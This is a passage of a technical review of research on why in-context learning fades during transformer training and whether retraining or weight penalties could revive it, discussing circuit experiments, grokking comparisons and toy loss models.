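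They then tested whether ICL appears because the random starting weights happen to contain most of an ICL circuit already. They retrained the network from the original starting weights with the same three heads (1, 4 and 7) disabled throughout. ICL still emerged, only slightly later than before, and faded a little more slowly. If those heads had held such a circuit, disabling them should have prevented ICL or delayed it considerably. Other first-layer heads must have done their job instead.

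The trained network depended on three particular heads, but a new training run did not need them. This is less surprising given the 2024 network, which also had three previous-token heads. Each of them alone could bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. Singh and colleagues could also train the network with only one second-layer head active, whichever head they chose, although it learned more slowly. Several heads can fill each role in the circuit, and which ones do may depend on small differences in how quickly they learn.

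The return of ICL wouldn't prove that the original circuit had recovered. A faded network might reuse its old previous-token heads or form new ones from other heads, and its accuracy could be the same either way. Researchers could tell these cases apart by switching off the original heads after ICL has returned. The control with heads 1, 4 and 7 doesn't show which is more likely, because it started from untrained weights. In a faded network, the remaining first-layer heads may already be used for CIWL and could be harder to repurpose.

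### How eight heads might store 12,800 associations

Reviving ICL by switching off a few heads that CIWL uses would be difficult, because ICL needs the same second-layer heads. The 12,800 stored associations also don't seem to divide neatly among these heads, since there are only eight, each working with vectors of length eight.

Singh and colleagues suspect that the heads store the associations in superposition, with many associations sharing the same few dimensions. This can work because each sequence uses only a couple of the associations. All eight heads seem to do the same thing when averaged over many sequences, but two heads can distribute their attention quite differently on a single sequence. The heads' average attention to the correct label also levels off at around 0.8 instead of approaching 1.

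To test whether this imperfect attention is useful, they lowered a head's "temperature", which concentrates its attention on the best match. This improved the head's accuracy when it was the only active head in the second layer, but often made the whole network worse when all the heads were active. So the heads appear to depend on one another's exact attention weights, including those that look like mistakes when we consider a head alone.

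By contrast, the contributions of the 2024 network's induction heads roughly added up. Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to superposition but call their evidence preliminary. The temperature test shows that the heads it was applied to interact non-additively, but it doesn't identify the individual associations or show how the heads encode them.

Work on language models makes the idea more plausible. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) breaks attention layers down into smaller units, each of which attends between certain kinds of token and has an interpretable effect. About a quarter of the learned units were spread over several heads. In the same paper, induction happens mostly in a single head, whereas other functions are in superposition. This resembles the contrast between the additive induction heads reported in 2024 and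 the interdependent CIWL heads reported in 2025, though the findings come from different networks and methods.

### Whether the same parts survive elsewhere

The clear division between a changing first layer and a stable second one was found in a small attention-only network that needed learned token positions to develop ICL. In a deeper network, several layers could share the previous-token work, and MLPs could store the associations. Swapping the first half of a 12-layer network might then show a much less clear division.

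Evidence from 12-layer networks on the same image task is less direct. In *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the final vector at the query's position. These vectors separated by the label the context gave to the query's class in networks with good ICL, and by the class itself in networks with good IWL. Chen and colleagues propose that the two abilities conflict because the network encodes the context and the images in a shared space. Their proposal is compatible with competition in the first layer of the small network, but it rests on correlations across training settings and checkpoints, which don't show which components persist when ICL fades.

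*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) reports nearly the reverse of the image-task result on a different task. Gibson, Cui and Reddy trained two-layer networks with MLPs on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains. Each chain is a table of probabilities for moving from each of ten states to the next, and the network has to predict the next state. It can estimate these probabilities from the sequence itself, which also works for chains it has never seen, or it can identify which training chain produced the sequence and use the probabilities stored in its weights. With an intermediate number of training chains, the networks first learned to generalise to new chains and later switched to using memorised ones.

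During the generalising phase, the first layer attends to the previous state. The second layer acts as a kind of induction head, finding earlier occurrences of the current state and averaging over what followed them. After the switch, the first layer still attends to the previous state, but the second layer no longer looks for matches. It spreads its attention over the whole sequence and averages information about all pairs of neighbouring states:

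φₙ = (1/n) × (sum of λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) for i from 1 to n)

prediction for the next state = ψ(sₙ, φₙ)

Here sᵢ is the state at position i. The first attention layer and its MLP compute λ, which turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector. The average of these vectors, φₙ, indicates which chain produced the sequence. The second MLP computes ψ, which combines this average with the current state to give the stored probabilities for the next state.

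Gibson and colleagues confirmed the role of φₙ by moving it between sequences. When they replaced the average from a chain A sequence with one from a chain B sequence, the network predicted according to chain B. This is good causal evidence for how the memorising circuit works.

A component seems more likely to survive if the new strategy also needs it, though this is an inference from two small cases. In the image task, CIWL still needs to match the query to one label and copy that label, which the second layer already does. In the Markov task, identifying the chain requires information about pairs of neighbouring states, which the first layer already gathers, but the model no longer needs to find a match with the current state. The evidence for survival is weaker in the Markov task. Gibson and colleagues compared attention patterns and traced the connections within each circuit, but this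 doesn't establish that the first layer from late in training would still support generalisation if paired with a second layer from earlier in training.

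## Retraining experiments and what they show about revival

Replacing the first half of the faded two-layer network with the first half from an earlier checkpoint restores ICL, but the previous-token heads then come from the checkpoint. To revive ICL through new training, the network would have to recover those heads or build new ones from its current weights. Singh and colleagues ran three retraining experiments in 2025 that come close to testing this. They designed the experiments to explain why ICL appears at all if CIWL eventually replaces it, so the results bear on revival only indirectly.

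In the table, the "first half" is again the embedding and first attention layer, and the "second half" is the second attention layer and the unembedding.

| Inherited weights | Weights that train | Training data | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of the faded network, clamped | First half, from scratch | ICL-only | A whole network trained from scratch | ICL emerges quickly, while the network trained from scratch stalls |
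| Second half of a network trained on CIWL-only data, clamped | First half, from scratch | ICL-only | Other checkpoints of the CIWL-only run | ICL emerges only with weights from about 10 to 32 million sequences |
| All weights of a network trained on CIWL-only data | All | Bursty | Other checkpoints of the CIWL-only run | ICL rises and fades from early checkpoints and never appears from late ones |

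### A faded second half speeds up learning

Singh and colleagues first trained a new network on ICL-only data with the usual 12,800 classes. The loss soon reached a long plateau. In their conference slides, they mark the plateau at log(2), or about 0.69, the loss of a network that gives each of the two context labels a probability of one half. The network had therefore learned to answer with a label from the context, but not to tell which of the two was correct.

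The same kind of network developed ICL within a few million sequences of bursty data, where it could also solve the task with stored associations. So ICL emerged more easily when it was optional than when it was the only solution. Singh and colleagues suspected that CIWL was helping ICL emerge, because both strategies need a second layer that finds and copies a label.

To test this, they trained on ICL-only data again but clamped the network's second half to its weights from the end of the bursty run, when ICL had disappeared, so only the first half could learn. ICL now emerged quickly, so the second half of a faded network is useful both for learning ICL and for running it when a first half from earlier in training is put back.

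The likely reason is that the induction circuit helps only once all its parts work, so improving one part early in training barely reduces the loss. When the second layer already works, any move towards previous-token attention reduces the loss immediately. Singh's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Learning dynamics of emergent in-context learning in transformers*, describes the sudden appearance of the induction circuit as three sub-circuits developing together, and adds that the later strategy shares two of the three.

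The plateau also suggests which inherited ability matters most. A network that guesses between the two context labels must already be able to copy labels from the context in some form. Better copying may still help, but the head start probably comes largely from the second layer's ability to match the query image to image-like information stored at a label's position. This is an inference from the loss value, since the network inherited the second half as a whole and Singh and colleagues didn't test matching and copying separately.

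The size of the head start also depends on how slowly a new network learns, which varies a lot between set-ups. Kapl and colleagues trained networks from scratch on ICL-only data in which each context had four exemplars from each of two classes, with the labels 0 and 1 redrawn every time. Their ordinary 4-layer and 12-layer networks both reached almost 100% accuracy within a million steps, though the 12-layer network took longer to start improving. Their task has only two labels and offers four matching examples instead of one, which may explain why it is easier. The 2024 two-layer network, which had far fewer classes, also left its plateau without inherited weights.

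ICL-only data therefore does not always cause the long stall. Singh and colleagues write in their abstract that only the simultaneous slow development of CIWL can enable ICL in their set-up, but the experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, that learning ICL alone is very slow there. A slow baseline is useful for studying revival because it makes a head start easy to see. In a set-up where new networks learn ICL almost at once, a faded network could retain just as much and still show little advantage.

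### Weights from a network that never had ICL

The faded network had gone through a period of strong ICL, which could have shaped its second layer, so Singh and colleagues repeated the test with weights that had no such history. They trained a network entirely on CIWL-only data, which ICL can't solve. They then took the second half from various checkpoints of this run, clamped it, and trained a new first half on ICL-only data.

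The network learned ICL only when the weights for its second half came from between 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences into the CIWL-only run, or about steps 306,000 to 984,000 at 32 sequences per step. It failed with earlier weights, presumably because the second layer had not yet learned to do anything useful, and it also failed with later weights.

Singh and colleagues located the two ends by binary search, repeatedly testing a checkpoint between one that worked and one that didn't. This is efficient, but it assumes that the result changes only once at each end. The limits also come from one set-up, and a different learning rate or number of classes would probably shift them.

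Within this window, the second layer can support ICL even though the network has never used ICL. Because training on CIWL alone can produce a similar speedup, the quick learning with the faded network's weights is not by itself evidence that ICL left a trace.

Singh and colleagues suggest that the later weights fail because the second layer has become too specialised for CIWL. This failure is specific to clamped weights. If the second layer could change, it might lose its specialisation after some training on ICL-only data, possibly faster than a new layer could learn from scratch. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a network with a long CIWL history can't learn ICL.

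### Whole CIWL networks on bursty data

In the remaining experiment, Singh and colleagues took complete networks from the CIWL-only run and continued training them, with nothing clamped, on bursty data, which both strategies can solve. When training resumed from early checkpoints, ICL rose and then faded as CIWL took over, much as in an ordinary run. When it resumed from later checkpoints, CIWL persisted and ICL never appeared.

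These results are consistent with a race in which ICL must form before CIWL can solve the task without it. The size of the training signal helps explain why. With the loss used here, the signal on the correct label's score is that label's probability minus 1. A network guessing between two labels gets a signal of −0.5. If CIWL already gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the signal is only −0.01, and learning ICL could barely reduce the loss further.

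The experiment also provides little evidence about whether such a network could learn ICL if it had to, because bursty data never require ICL. The late checkpoints show only that ICL doesn't arise by itself once CIWL is fully formed.

The two experiments with CIWL-only checkpoints also succeed for different reasons. A second layer from very early in training doesn't help when clamped, because it can't improve, but a whole network from that early may still develop ICL on bursty data, because it is nearly new and all its parts can learn. The window of 10 to 32 million sequences therefore applies to reusing the second layer unchanged, and we can't use it as a deadline for reviving a whole network.

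More bursty data probably won't restore ICL in a faded network. The very long run of the two-layer network supports this, since CIWL remained dominant to the end. The one known exception is the variant with MLPs in which ICL returned on its own. Otherwise, reviving ICL through training seems to require data on which CIWL fails, such as ICL-only data.

### Why one second half stayed reusable and the other did not

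The second half of the network from the end of the bursty run still helped a new first half learn ICL, but the second half from late in the CIWL-only run did not. Both networks relied on CIWL, so something else about their training must account for the difference.

One possibility is that ICL left a trace. In the bursty run, the second-layer heads formed while ICL was strong and supported it for millions of sequences. CIWL then began using these heads, which already worked as induction heads, and may have left them close to their original form. Singh and colleagues mention this kind of path dependence as a possible confound. If it is the explanation, the faded network retains something specifically because it once used ICL.

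The other possibility is that the data kept the second layer reusable. In every bursty sequence, the exemplar before the correct label belongs to the query's class. If the first layer passes on even a little information about that exemplar, the second layer gets an extra clue, provided it can still match the exemplar to the query. Training might therefore preserve this matching ability after ICL has stopped determining the answers. In CIWL-only data, the exemplar before the correct label comes from an unrelated class, so it provides no useful clue. The two layers can then learn any internal code that links a query to its label, including one that a real exemplar can't easily imitate.

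The length of training could also explain part of the difference. The bursty run had completed its cycle by about 20 million sequences, which is within the useful window of the CIWL-only run. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because a sequence of one kind may advance training more than a sequence of the other. Still, the faded second half may have been reusable partly because it had trained for a relatively short time. The bursty run that Singh and colleagues extended to 16 times its original length could settle this. If the second half from the end of that run no longer supports ICL, then reusability is also lost on bursty data, only later.

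Telling the first two explanations apart requires a network that learned from bursty data but never had ICL. Singh and colleagues have already trained one by blocking previous-token attention in the first layer, and its second half could also be given the clamped test. If that half helped a new first half learn ICL, a trace of earlier ICL would not be needed to explain the result. If it didn't help, the result would be harder to interpret, because the block also stopped the first layer from passing on the clue that is supposed to keep the second layer reusable.

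The reverse experiment would help with that case. Researchers could take the bursty network at its peak of ICL, switch it to CIWL-only data, and test its second half after much more than 32 million sequences. If the weights were still reusable, that would suggest a lasting trace of ICL, whereas failure on the usual schedule would suggest that the data matter more.

The evidence doesn't yet distinguish between the explanations, and several of them may be true at once. But the useful window of the CIWL-only run shows that a second layer can become reusable with no history of ICL. At most, a trace of ICL would explain why the layer stays reusable for longer.

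### The missing test

None of these experiments briefly trains a whole faded network on ICL-only data. The clamped test with the faded second half comes closest, but it replaces the faded first half with a new one, which removes the part of the network that changed most when ICL faded. The test also keeps the second half fixed, which protects the inherited circuit from damage while the first half is still learning.

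An intact faded network might recover more slowly than the hybrid. Its first-layer heads have learned to attend from each label to itself, and training would have to reverse that, so they might learn previous-token attention more slowly than heads with random weights. But the first layer may still contain most of what it needs to copy the previous exemplar, in which case the intact network could recover faster.

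A limited search of research papers found no experiment that tried to restore ICL in a network after it had faded. The search didn't cover forum posts, code repositories or peer reviews, so someone may well have tried it. Kapl and colleagues trained on both bursty and ICL-only data, but used separate networks for each. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) reports that a modified form of fine-tuning improved how GPT-2 handles unfamiliar tokens, but it doesn't test recovery in a network whose ICL was seen to fade.

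### Relearning deleted grammar rules

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a different kind of forgetting. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, they trained transformers on an artificial grammar, made them stop using some of its rules, and then measured how quickly the models relearned those rules.

The grammar builds a sequence as a tree, expanding one root symbol into two symbols, then each of those into two more. After four levels there are 16 symbols, which are the tokens given to the network. The main experiment uses 24 possible symbols, and at every level each symbol has six possible expansions, or rules. The network first learned to predict the next token in sequences that used all six rules. Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six, without directly penalising the other three.

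The share of expansions in the network's output that used deleted rules soon fell from about half to nearly zero at every level. But its internal representations barely changed for a long time. When Luo and colleagues replaced a permitted expansion in the input with a deleted one that had the same meaning, the network's internal vector stayed almost the same, and the network could still predict what came next. It lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning.

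The two changes have different causes. Suppressing the rules reduces the loss, so successive updates push the weights in a consistent direction, and the distance they travel grows in proportion to ηt, where η is the learning rate and t the number of steps. The later loss of the representations seems to come from random variation between batches. Random steps partly cancel out, so the distance grows only as η√t. The time needed to travel a given distance is then

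consistent push: t ∝ 1/η

accumulated noise: t ∝ 1/η²

Lowering the learning rate tenfold should delay the suppression tenfold and the loss of the representations a hundredfold. Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate over a tenfold range, and their curves lined up when they rescaled time in these two ways.

To measure relearning, the researchers took checkpoints from throughout the fine-tuning and trained them on the full grammar again. They counted the steps until the deleted rules made up 45% of the expansions at a given level, close to the 50% in the full grammar. For comparison, they trained the same architecture from random weights.

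After the quick suppression, the fine-tuned network relearned the rules at the upper three levels faster than the new network learned them, and the advantage was larger at higher levels. It was slower at the lowest level, because a new network learns those simple rules within very few steps, while the fine-tuned network first has to undo their suppression. The advantage shrank with longer fine-tuning, and from the latest checkpoint the fine-tuned network relearned only the root rules faster. These results come from a single random seed, so the exact points at which the advantage disappears are uncertain.

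Relearning also began to slow while the representations were still almost intact. Continued fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable, and reversing this took more steps. Slow recovery therefore does not prove that the underlying knowledge is gone.

Luo and colleagues also ran a test on real text, with the control missing from their grammar experiment. They trained an 8-layer transformer on documents that mixed English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French in fewer than 100 steps. When they retrained it on mixed text after 100 steps of fine-tuning, its French recovered almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, recovery took much longer, nearly as long as a network trained only on English took to learn French. The English-only network learned French faster than one with random weights.

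The English-only control suggests that most of the long-fine-tuned network's advantage over a new one came from structure that English and French share. Without this control, the advantage would have looked like a remnant of the network's French. CIWL could mislead researchers in the same way, because it shares a second layer with ICL.

However, we can't apply these timescales to fading ICL. Luo and colleagues changed the data so that the deleted rules no longer occurred, whereas ICL fades even though the data stay the same and ICL still works on them. The grammar rules and the French vocabulary are also knowledge stored in the weights, while ICL is a procedure for using the context.

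The most important difference is that fine-tuning on fewer rules gives the network nothing new to learn, so the old representations mostly decay through noise, whereas CIWL is a new strategy that takes over parts of the network that ICL was using. The first layer of the two-layer network changed at the same time as the network's behaviour, so there may be no long period in which ICL is suppressed but its whole circuit remains intact. Luo and colleagues also tried fine-tuning with newly drawn rules, which is more like CIWL replacing ICL, but they left a thorough analysis for later work.

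### What a decisive test would look like

The same approach could work for ICL. Researchers would take the two-layer network at several stages of fading, unfreeze all its weights and train it on ICL-only data for a short, fixed period. They could start from the peak of ICL, the point where flip accuracy falls below 0.5, the later period when flip accuracy is near 0 but the ICL evaluator is still above chance, and the point where both have reached their minimum. They could also start from the end of the extended run, when CIWL has been dominant for a very long time. The network is small and goes through its full cycle quickly, so repeating the experiment with several seeds should be feasible.

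One comparison would be with a new network that has the same architecture, data and learning rate, and a fresh optimizer state. The other would be with a network that learned CIWL but never had ICL. The best candidate is the network with previous-token attention blocked, because it was trained on the same sort of sequences as the faded one. Researchers would remove the block before retraining. A network from the CIWL-only run would be a less exact match because its training data also differed.

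If the faded network learned ICL faster than both a new network and one with no history of ICL, that would be good evidence that something specific to its earlier ICL had survived. If it was faster than the new network but no faster than the one with no history of ICL, its advantage would come from CIWL, and calling the result a revival would be misleading. The faded network could also be slower than a new one, as happened with the lowest-level grammar rules. In that case its stored associations would be interfering with learning, though parts of the old circuit might still be there.

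Training loss would be a poor measure of recovery, especially early in retraining. If the faded network gave one of the two context labels a probability of 0.99, and that label were wrong half the time on ICL-only data, its average loss would be about 2.3. It could reduce this to 0.69 by becoming less confident, without recovering any ICL. Recovery would have to be measured as improvement on the ICL evaluator from each checkpoint's own starting score, because otherwise a partly faded network would seem to recover very quickly.

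The experiment would also need the flip and CIWL evaluators. A rise in flip accuracy could mean that ICL has become strong enough to override the stored associations, or that retraining has erased them so they no longer compete with ICL. The first explanation is more likely if CIWL accuracy remains high, but a fall to chance means the network has replaced the stored associations with ICL.

Finally, researchers could return the retrained network to bursty data and see how long ICL lasts. Short retraining would not change the conditions under which CIWL replaced ICL the first time, so ICL would probably fade again unless something else about the training changed.

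## Weight penalties that keep in-context learning from fading

Adding an L2 penalty on the weights changes the conditions under which ICL fades without changing the data. In the 2023 experiments, Singh and colleagues found this to be the most robust way to make ICL last.

### How a penalty changes the preferred solution

L2 regularization adds the squares of the weights to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (sum of w² over all weights w)

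The constant λ sets the penalty's strength. Singh and colleagues applied this form of the penalty to all parameters except those of batch normalisation, a rescaling step.

Suppose two solutions label every training sequence correctly. One uses ICL and gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, for a prediction loss of about 0.010. The other uses stored associations and reaches 0.999, for a loss of about 0.001. Without a penalty, the second solution has the lower loss. With a penalty, ICL has the lower total loss if

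λ × (sum of squares for stored associations − sum of squares for ICL) > 0.009

If λ is 0.00001, the two sums have to differ by more than 900, and if λ is 0.0001, by more than 90. These numbers are only illustrative. The comparison doesn't guarantee that training will move from one solution to the other, because the networks in between may have a higher loss than either.

The penalty also affects weights that no longer do anything. With learning rate η, a step of plain gradient descent is

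new w = w − η × (slope of the prediction loss) − 2ηλw

For an idle weight, the slope is zero and only the last term remains. With the highest learning rate of the 2023 runs, 0.0003, and a λ of 0.0001, such a weight would take about 17 million steps to shrink to 37% of its size. But Singh and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size. This also rescales the penalty, so an idle weight can shrink much faster. Weight decay in the strict sense avoids the rescaling by shrinking the weights directly. Researchers often use the names of the two methods interchangeably, but the same λ can have quite different effects in each.

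### The 2023 sweep

Singh and colleagues trained networks with increasing values of λ. Without a penalty, ICL rose and faded as usual. As the penalty increased, the decline became gentler, until ICL accuracy stayed level after its peak. IWL became transient instead, though its rise and fall were so small that they are visible only on a magnified scale. Singh and colleagues claim only that fading disappeared on the timescales they tested.

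When λ was above 0.0001, ICL faded again, and accuracy on the IWL evaluator never rose above zero. Singh and colleagues call these networks over-regularized. ICL probably also needs some large weights, because an attention head can't focus on one position unless that position's match score is well above the others.

In the penalised runs, the training loss levelled off at a higher value instead of continuing to drop. This is partly because the plotted loss includes the penalty, so we can't tell from the plateau how much worse the predictions became.

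The penalised networks kept in-context learning but had little or no in-weights learning. Singh and colleagues concluded that stopping training at the right time was still the only effective way to get both.

### The low-norm argument and grokking

Singh and colleagues inferred that the ICL circuit has a lower norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) than the IWL circuit. This is plausible because the ICL circuit can use one matching and copying procedure for every class, while the IWL circuit has to store each association in its weights.

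They inferred this from which strategy survived the penalty and did not report separate norms for the two circuits. A penalty might also help ICL simply by slowing memorisation, in which case ICL would still fade in a long enough run. But slower memorisation wouldn't explain why IWL accuracy rose and then fell, which is some evidence against this.

The idea of using a penalty came from research on grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. Weight decay is known to encourage grokking. Singh and colleagues describe the fading of in-context learning as the opposite of grokking, since the network moves from a more general solution to a less general one. If a penalty favours the general solution in both cases, it should encourage grokking and hold back fading.

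Grokking experiments also suggest that the best λ depends on other settings. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) describes 1,890 small transformers trained on addition modulo 23, each with a different combination of learning rate and weight decay. Over part of that range, the researchers fitted the boundary between memorising and grokking with

η = A/λ

where A is a constant. On this rule, halving the learning rate doubles the weight decay needed for grokking. These networks used plain gradient descent, so the rule may not hold under Adam, but we shouldn't expect the 2023 limit of 0.0001 to carry over to other training settings.

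Fading resembles a decline seen in some networks long after grokking. In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026), networks that had learned to generalise later became much worse on new examples, while training accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Weight decay reduced this decline in a simple network without attention but did not eliminate it.

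The analogy with grokking is imperfect. A network that memorises before grokking gets new examples of its task wrong, whereas the strategy that replaces ICL in the image task handles new bursty sequences well. That strategy fails only when the pairing of classes and labels changes, and ordinary training does not penalise this failure.

### Penalising one part of the network

Singh and colleagues also applied weight decay to one group of weights at a time. ICL still faded when they penalised only the attention layers, but it faded less when they penalised only the MLPs or only the image encoder. They cite earlier work that locates stored facts in MLPs and conclude that the penalty helped ICL by weakening its competitor.

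The reason that penalising the image encoder helps is less clear. It may be that the encoder, which trained along with the rest of the network, could do some of the memorising itself by producing vectors that already indicate the class. Consistent with this, when Chen and colleagues widened the encoder's output from 64 to 512 numbers, ICL almost vanished and IWL improved substantially, even though an extra layer reduced the vectors to 64 numbers before they reached the transformer.

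A penalty can also make ICL fade. Nguyen and Reddy (2024) found this in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, using a smaller network with one attention layer followed by a three-layer MLP. The network has to learn a fixed set of items, each a random vector of 63 numbers with one of two labels. The context contains 100 labelled items, and the query is an exact copy of one of them. Each context token combines an item with its label, as in the sphere task of Dragutinović and colleagues.

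The network memorised the labels and never developed in-context learning when there were far fewer than about 10,000 items, but reliably developed it when there were far more. In-context learning then faded on much longer runs, but only if the penalty was heavier on the attention weights than on the MLP.

Nguyen and Reddy also varied the strength of the attention penalty. ICL faded sooner with stronger penalties, and with weak ones it didn't fade before the run ended. With some penalties, the network never reached 99% ICL accuracy. In a simplified mathematical version of the network, ICL did not fade without a penalty.

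| Experiment | Weights penalised | What happened to ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, 12 layers | None | Faded |
| | All, moderately | Stayed level over the period tested |
| | All, with λ above 0.0001 | Faded |
| | Attention only | Faded |
| | MLPs only, or image encoder only | Faded less |
| Nguyen and Reddy, one attention layer | Attention more than MLP | Faded, and sooner with a stronger penalty |
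| Nguyen and Reddy, simplified model | None | Did not fade |

### Which strategy bears the cost

A penalty preserved ICL in one set of results and removed it in the other. The difference can be explained by which strategy depends on the penalised weights. In Nguyen and Reddy's network, attention carries out ICL and the MLP memorises. While few items are memorised, strong attention reduces the prediction loss by more than it adds to the penalty. As the MLP learns more labels, attention contributes less to the predictions but adds just as much to the penalty, so training shrinks the attention weights. This explanation also fits the 2023 results, where penalising the parts that probably held the stored associations helped preserve ICL, while penalising attention did not.

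A uniform weight penalty applies to both memorisation and in-context learning (ICL), and its effect depends on how much weight each one needs. This effect is hard to predict in a larger network. Nguyen and Reddy note that the output of attention may pass through an MLP before it affects the answer, so a penalty on the MLP could slow both memorisation and ICL. They suggest that such overlaps may explain the "puzzling observations" of 2023.

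ICL faded in the 12-layer network without any penalty, so penalising attention can't be the general cause of fading. Differences between the tasks may explain why ICL faded there without one. In 2025, Singh and colleagues found that ICL lasts when the query is identical to an exemplar in the context, as it always is in Nguyen and Reddy's task. Stored associations may therefore have little advantage in that task until a penalty puts ICL at a disadvantage. In the image task, the query is usually a different drawing of the character, which is harder to match, so stored associations may have the advantage from the start.

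The division between attention and MLPs also does not apply to the two-layer network from 2025, which has no MLPs and a fixed image encoder. In that network, CIWL uses the same second-layer heads as ICL, so penalising those heads would put both strategies at a disadvantage. A selective penalty would have to distinguish between different functions of the same weights, which is not possible just by choosing which type of layer to penalise.

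### What the 2023 tests could miss

The sweep predates the discovery of CIWL, and Singh and colleagues interpreted its results as a contest between ICL and pure IWL. But CIWL works only when the correct label is in the context, so low accuracy on the IWL evaluator doesn't show that the penalized networks had stopped using stored associations. In the over-regularized networks, where ICL faded and IWL never appeared, CIWL could have replaced ICL, or the networks could simply have become worse at the task.

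The flat ICL curves have a similar weakness, because a network can do well on the ICL evaluator even if ICL isn't its dominant strategy. A penalised network might still be able to read labels from the context but use CIWL on ordinary training sequences. Repeating the sweep with the CIWL and flip evaluators would show whether the penalty keeps ICL dominant or just available.

If ICL's competitor is CIWL, the low-norm argument also needs revising to compare only the weights that the two do not share. In the two-layer network, these seem to lie mainly in the first half. ICL may well have the lower norm there too, but we can't tell from the 2023 sweep. The benefit also doesn't necessarily extend to every form of ICL, since *Dual Process Learning* reports that L2 regularization fails to preserve structural ICL, which has to work even for tokens with random embeddings.

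### Switching on a penalty after ICL has faded

The 2023 sweep shows only that the penalty can prevent ICL from fading, since it was already part of the training loss while ICL was developing. A search of preprints, including 2025 and 2026 work on weight decay, found no experiment that added a penalty after a network had lost ICL, so whether regularization can revive ICL appears to be untested. The search did not cover the wider web.

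In the closest comparison, *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, Ali (2026) switched weight decay on for only part of training. In the task, each of eight symbols stands for a fixed reordering of 16 keys. A two-layer transformer receives a key and two symbols, and has to apply both reorderings in turn. Ali trained it on some pairs of symbols and tested it on the others, so memorising the training pairs was not enough.

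Without weight decay, the network scored about 15% on new pairs after 20,000 steps, compared with 91% when weight decay was on throughout. Ali then applied weight decay for only 5,000 steps, at four times the strength to keep the total the same. Applying it in the first quarter of training made no difference, but applying it in the second quarter raised accuracy to 93%.

The last quarter is the most relevant to revival, but the paper gives two conflicting accuracies for it, 73.5% in the results section and 15% in the introduction. Another late window, shorter and with a stronger penalty, reached 50%, which makes the higher figure more believable. If that figure is right, a late penalty can move a network that would otherwise memorise towards a more general solution. However, finding a general solution late is different from regaining one that the network had lost. The importance of timing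 also varied by task. On modular arithmetic, a well-chosen constant weight decay produced grokking five times faster than weight decay limited to part of training.

Ali's explanation for the successful windows is that shrinking the memorised associations brings back errors on the training data, and the general solution can then grow because it reduces those errors. A penalty might similarly revive ICL in a faded network on bursty data by weakening CIWL until previous-token attention becomes useful again.

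The same penalty could destroy what is left of ICL. In the grammar experiments of Luo and colleagues, unused representations lasted a long time because only random variation between batches degraded them. A penalty would push unused weights towards zero at every step. In the two-layer network, the second layer would be fairly safe because CIWL still uses it, but any leftover mechanism for copying the previous exemplar might disappear before it became useful.

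Recent studies of language models show that weight penalties have lasting effects, but they measure loss, not the persistence of ICL. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that stronger weight decay narrows the gap between training and validation loss, which suggests less overfitting to the training text. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026), early weight decay left the weights smaller long after it ended, so later updates were larger relative to the weights. A temporary penalty might therefore keep affecting a network after its removal, which would matter to anyone hoping to restore ICL with a short period of regularization.

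Researchers could test restoration directly by continuing to train copies of a faded network on the same bursty data, some with a weight penalty and some without. The penalty's initial strength should fall within the range that prevented fading. In networks with MLPs, one version could penalize only the MLPs and image encoder, sparing the attention heads. If ICL was still declining when the penalty began and its accuracy then levelled off, the penalty would only have prevented further loss. As with retraining on ICL-only data, researchers would have to measure recovery relative to each network's starting ICL and flip scores, and compare it with a new network trained under the same penalty.

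## Mathematical models of fading and what they imply for recovery

Without a direct revival experiment, mathematical models give some idea of what one might find. Researchers built them to explain why ICL rises and fades, so most of their implications for recovery have to be inferred. The models differ on how much remains after fading, largely because they are built on different assumptions about whether ICL shares parts with the strategy that replaces it.

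### A toy loss with shared parts

In 2025, Singh and colleagues proposed a model that represents parts of the two-layer network's circuits as vectors. The vectors b and c stand for the second-layer parts that both strategies use. The vector a stands for the first layer's role in ICL, and d for its role in CIWL. Each vector has a true value, marked with a star, that training has to find. The loss is

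L = (L1 + μ1) × L2 + α‖a⊗d‖²

L1 = ‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖²

L2 = ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖²

Here a⊗b⊗c is the array of all products of one entry from each vector, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. L1 is the error of ICL and L2 is the error of CIWL. Because each error depends on a product of three vectors, improving one vector reduces the error only slightly while the others are still wrong, as with the parts of an induction circuit.

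Because the two errors are multiplied, either strategy can lower the loss. The constant μ1 gives CIWL a long-term advantage because perfect ICL makes L1 zero but still leaves a loss of μ1 × L2, which only CIWL can remove. The last term represents competition for the first layer. It is zero only if a or d is zero, and α sets its strength.

Singh and colleagues simulated the model with 20 entries each in a, b and c, 160 entries in d, and both constants at 0.1. Longer vectors take longer to learn, so a reaches its target before d does. The pull on d is proportional to L1 + μ1, so it weakens once ICL works but never disappears. As d slowly improves, L2 shrinks, and the pull on a towards its target shrinks in proportion, until the competition term drives a to zero.

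The simulated ICL therefore rose and then faded with most of the 12 random seeds shown, although a few simulations never left the initial plateau. The model also unexpectedly showed CIWL worsening briefly when ICL was almost fully learned. The researchers then re-examined the real transformer and found a similar bump in its loss on the CIWL evaluator. This match is encouraging, but they don't fully understand what causes the bump.

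### Why the original data would not bring ICL back

Singh and colleagues did not use the model to study recovery, but its equations have consequences for it. The first is an inference about a faded network that continues training on bursty data. Leaving out constant factors from the way they scale the norms, training moves a according to

da/dt = L2 × (pull towards a\*) − 2α‖d‖²a

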